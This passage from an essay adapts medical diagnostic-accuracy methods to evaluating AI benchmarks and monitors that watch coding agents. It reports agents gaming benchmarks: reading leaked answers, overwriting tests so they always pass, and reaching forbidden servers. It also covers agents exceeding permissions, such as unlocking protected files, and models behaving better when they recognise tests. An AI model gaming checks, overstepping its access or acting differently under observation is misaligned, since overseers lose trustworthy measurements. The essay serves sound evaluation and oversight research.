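A flow diagram shows how many cases entered the study, how many dropped out at each stage and why. It exposes faults that the other rules allow, such as quietly dropping the cases that a system couldn't handle. Some medical tests give results that are neither positive nor negative in up to 40% of patients, and leaving those out biases the accuracy estimate if they don't occur at random. The AI equivalents are crashed runs, refusals, sessions too long for the monitor to read and verdicts that the scoring script can't parse. Long sessions are often the difficult ones, so they are rarely lost at random.

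Cohen and colleagues describe a simple way to handle missing results by calculating accuracy twice, once counting them all as correct (the best case) and once counting them all as wrong (the worst case). They also want the full table of counts, because investigators often miscalculate percentages. In one of their examples, a study of whether driving over speed bumps hurts people with suspected appendicitis, the table shows that 33 of the 34 patients with appendicitis felt pain, as did 21 of the 30 without it. Readers can use these counts to calculate a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 30%. An AI evaluator can easily produce both the diagram and the table from the logs.

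### What AI checklists already cover

AI researchers have also written checklists. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, present one for benchmarks in which an AI agent carries out a task. It covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity means that a pass indicates success.

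When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, had a clear case of input leakage because the right answers stayed in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent that did nothing succeeded on 38% of the tasks, because those tasks were impossible by design and the right outcome was to leave everything unchanged.

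SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password. It could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. This would be an extreme case of incorporation, because the index test would determine its own reference standard.

The checklist is strong where medical instruments are weak, because patients don't tamper with the laboratory. It has less to offer on how evaluators select cases and who sees what:

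| Rule | STARD-AI | Checklist of Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended use | Report it, with the intended user | State the capability measured |
| Sample cases as they arrive | Report how cases were chosen | No item |
| Fix thresholds beforehand | Report which were fixed | No item |
| Hide the right answer from the system | Report whether it was available | Isolate the agent from the answer |
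| Hide the system's answer from the labellers | Report whether it was available | No item |
| Use one trustworthy reference standard | Describe it and justify the choice | Verify the labels and tests, and give evidence of a judge's accuracy |
| Account for every case | Flow diagram | No item |

The missing item on labellers matters most when the benchmark uses a language model as a judge. Zhu and colleagues want evidence that the judge agrees with humans, but an evaluator could supply it using humans who saw the judge's verdict while labelling. One extra line on whether the labellers could see the verdict would fix this.

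Zhu and colleagues also used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications. For one kind of attack, the grader checked the database log for a "sleep" command, but a logged command hadn't necessarily run. This inflated performance by 32.5%. The researchers found another fault after noticing that agents passed one type of attack suspiciously often. The agents could reach a supposedly forbidden server directly, and blocking that route lowered their success rate by 10%.

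A longer checklist isn't necessarily better. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, a healthcare review, notes that STARD-AI's length may discourage people from using it and that it lacks detailed instructions for authors. An evaluator with little time is best off starting with the flow diagram, because anyone who draws one honestly will probably notice most of the other problems.

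### A monitor for coding agents, evaluated twice

A made-up example shows how the rules work together. A company wants a monitor that reads its coding agents' sessions and alerts an engineer if an agent did something without permission, such as unlocking a protected file.

For the first evaluation, the team collects 200 sessions, about half from agents told to misbehave and the rest from simple exercises. The files include the users' last messages, and many of the bad sessions end with the user asking, annoyed, what the agent has just done. An engineer who can see the monitor's verdicts labels 100 sessions bad and 100 fine. The monitor returns no score for ten very long sessions, eight of them bad, so the team drops all ten. It then picks the threshold that gives the best result. The monitor flags 88 of the 92 remaining bad sessions and 3 of the 98 fine ones, for a sensitivity of 96% and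 a specificity of 97%.

This evaluation breaks most of the rules. Counting the eight lost bad sessions as misses would alone lower the sensitivity to 88%, and how much the other faults inflated the reported figure can't be estimated from the data.

The redesign starts from the intended use. The monitor will read each session when the agent submits its work, before any human has responded, and the engineer can read about 20 alerts per working day. The team therefore uses the previous month's sessions to set a threshold that produces about that many alerts, which requires no labels. It then freezes the threshold, prompt and model version, and runs the monitor silently for four weeks. Existing safeguards stay on, but the team removes their alerts from the files reviewers will read.

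Two reviewers judge each selected session independently. They get the sessions in random order without the monitor's scores, and a third reviewer settles disagreements where possible. They may use evidence that the monitor didn't have, such as the user's later complaint, because the reference standard should be as well informed as possible. Since the monitor ran silently, none of that evidence is a reaction to its alerts. The flow diagram, in words, is:

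- Agents began 20,400 sessions. The team excluded 400 in which the agent took no action, under a rule written beforehand, which left 20,000.
- The monitor flagged 400 sessions, passed 19,400 and returned no score for 200.
- Reviewers read all 400 flagged sessions. They found 120 bad and 265 fine, and couldn't decide on 15.
- They read all 200 sessions without a score, and found 20 bad and 180 fine.
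- They read a random 970 of the passed sessions, one in 20. They found 4 bad and 964 fine, and couldn't decide on 2.

Each passed session in the sample stands for 20. Counting the undecided ones as fine for now, the full table is:

| | Bad | Fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Passed | 80 | 19,320 | 19,400 |
| No score | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 220 | 19,780 | 20,000 |

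A session without a score produces no alert, so it counts as unflagged. Sensitivity is 55% (120 of 220 bad sessions), and specificity is 98.6%. Thirty percent of the alerts are correct, compared with 97% in the first evaluation, where half the sessions were bad.

The 55% is uncertain because it depends on four bad sessions in the sample. The 95% interval for the number of bad sessions that the monitor passed runs from about 22 to 204, which gives a sensitivity anywhere from 74% down to 35%. The undecided sessions add to the uncertainty. The sensitivity would be 46% if the two in the sample were bad and the 15 flagged ones were fine, and 57% if the two were fine and the 15 were bad. The two in the sample matter more than the 15 flagged ones because each represents 20 sessions.

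The diagram also suggests an improvement that takes little extra work. If the company sends every session without a score to the engineer, it catches 20 more bad sessions and raises the sensitivity to 64%, while the engineer reads ten more sessions each working day. The first evaluation left out the evidence for this.

At 15 minutes per session, the redesign takes a combined 785 hours for two reviewers to each label all 1,570 sessions, compared with 50 hours for one engineer to label the original 200. A company that can't spare that much time could review fewer of the flagged sessions, since the uncertainty comes mainly from the sessions the monitor passed.

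### No settled reference standard

Medical diagnoses, like judgements about whether an agent exceeded its instructions, are often open to reasonable disagreement. This is the best reply to critics who object to the comparison with medicine on the grounds that a fracture is a fact. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013) observes that many conditions have no single error-free test, so investigators ask a panel of experts to reach a diagnosis from several tests together. The review also found that guidance on running such panels was lacking.

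A panel for an AI evaluation should get all the evidence except the index test's result. Its members should record their own verdicts before they talk to each other, so that the evaluator can report how often they disagreed. The score then measures agreement with a panel of that kind, and a different panel might give a different score. In the thrombosis studies that relied on expert adjudication, reported sensitivity was 9.6 points lower for ultrasound and reported specificity was 11.8 points lower for other imaging, although the patients and tests also differed.

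Evaluators can also narrow the question. Lim and Neo use a broad judge that scores from 1 to 10 how far an agent went beyond its mandate. They also use narrow judges that each decide only whether one particular thing happened, such as any attempt to make a locked file writable, and that mark close verdicts. People will agree on the narrow question far more often, but a monitor tested only on that question could miss every other kind of overreach.

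### Systems that recognise tests

A capable AI system may notice that a situation is artificial and behave better than it otherwise would. In that case, even a perfectly blinded evaluation measures the wrong behaviour. Diagnostic studies of elbows don't have this problem, because being studied doesn't change how an elbow bends.

One response is Lim and Neo's continuation method, which extends real sessions. A judge compared the continued sessions with other real ones and picked the continued session as more realistic 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios that an auditor had invented from scratch. A scan of 900 audits found no agent that stated outright that it was under evaluation and five that seemed unsure, including one that called an invented identifier a "fake mocked value". The same scan raised one flag in 100 untouched real sessions.

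The realism result is weaker than it looks because it comes from only ten original sessions. The judge read the real part of each session together with at most three exchanges the auditor had added, so the real part may have hidden flaws in the added exchanges. The scan also detects only suspicions that an agent writes down.

A stronger reply is to avoid staged tests. The redesigned evaluation uses sessions of ordinary work, so the agents have no test to recognise and the monitor gets the same input as it will in use. Evaluators still need staged tests for dangers too rare or too serious to wait for, and they should treat good behaviour in those tests as weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

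### Tasks beyond the graders' ability

A reference standard is supposed to be more trustworthy than the index test, but it isn't when an AI system judges more accurately than the people grading it. Suppose a perfect monitor flags 100 bad sessions, but the reviewers understand only 80 of them well enough to see what is wrong. The other 20 correct flags count as false alarms, so a worse monitor that misses the same problems as the reviewers would appear more precise.

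Medical investigators face a similar problem whenever a new test is better than the old reference standard. One solution is to wait, because a tumour that nobody could see on the first scan may be obvious a year later. Similarly, a security hole that reviewers overlooked may be discovered when someone exploits it. The evaluator has to follow up flagged and unflagged cases equally to avoid reintroducing differential verification.

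Other tasks have answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as proofs that a computer can verify line by line. Evaluators can also create cases whose answer they know because they made them. *AUDIT-AI* uses machine-written texts generated for the study, so nobody has to judge by reading which texts a machine wrote. Similarly, an engineer can plant a fault in working code, even one they couldn't have found themselves, and see whether the monitor finds it. But planted faults are limited to what people can think of, which is spectrum bias again. None of these methods helps much with open-ended work, such as judging whether an AI's research plan is sound, so the objection still applies to that work.

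### Models that change between evaluation and use

Cohen and colleagues point out that accuracy is not a fixed property of a test and that medical procedures change over time, which is why investigators report dates and settings. AI models change faster. A company may replace a model several times in a year, while a chemical test kit stays much the same, so an evaluation that takes three months may describe a model that is no longer in use.

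The test environment can also change. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, 13 of the 46 tasks in the web browser section had stopped working because the layout or functions of real websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points. Testing on a frozen copy of the environment prevents such errors, but the copy gradually stops resembling the web that agents have to use.

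The practical reply is to treat each new version as a new index test and reuse the reviewers' labels. In the monitor example, the labels can be reused because they describe the sessions, whichever monitor is being tested. Suppose an updated monitor, run on the 1,570 reviewed sessions, flags 110 of the 120 bad ones that the old monitor flagged, 15 of the 20 that it couldn't score, and 2 of the 4 that it passed. Those last two each represent 20 sessions, so the estimated sensitivity is 165 of 220, or 75%. The company can get this figure by running the new monitor, with no further review.

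If developers keep adjusting the monitor until it does well on the same sessions, the result becomes as optimistic as one based on a threshold chosen after seeing the data. If the coding agents change, their new sessions may contain faults that the old ones didn't. The company then needs fresh sessions, which it could collect by having reviewers read a small random sample every week.
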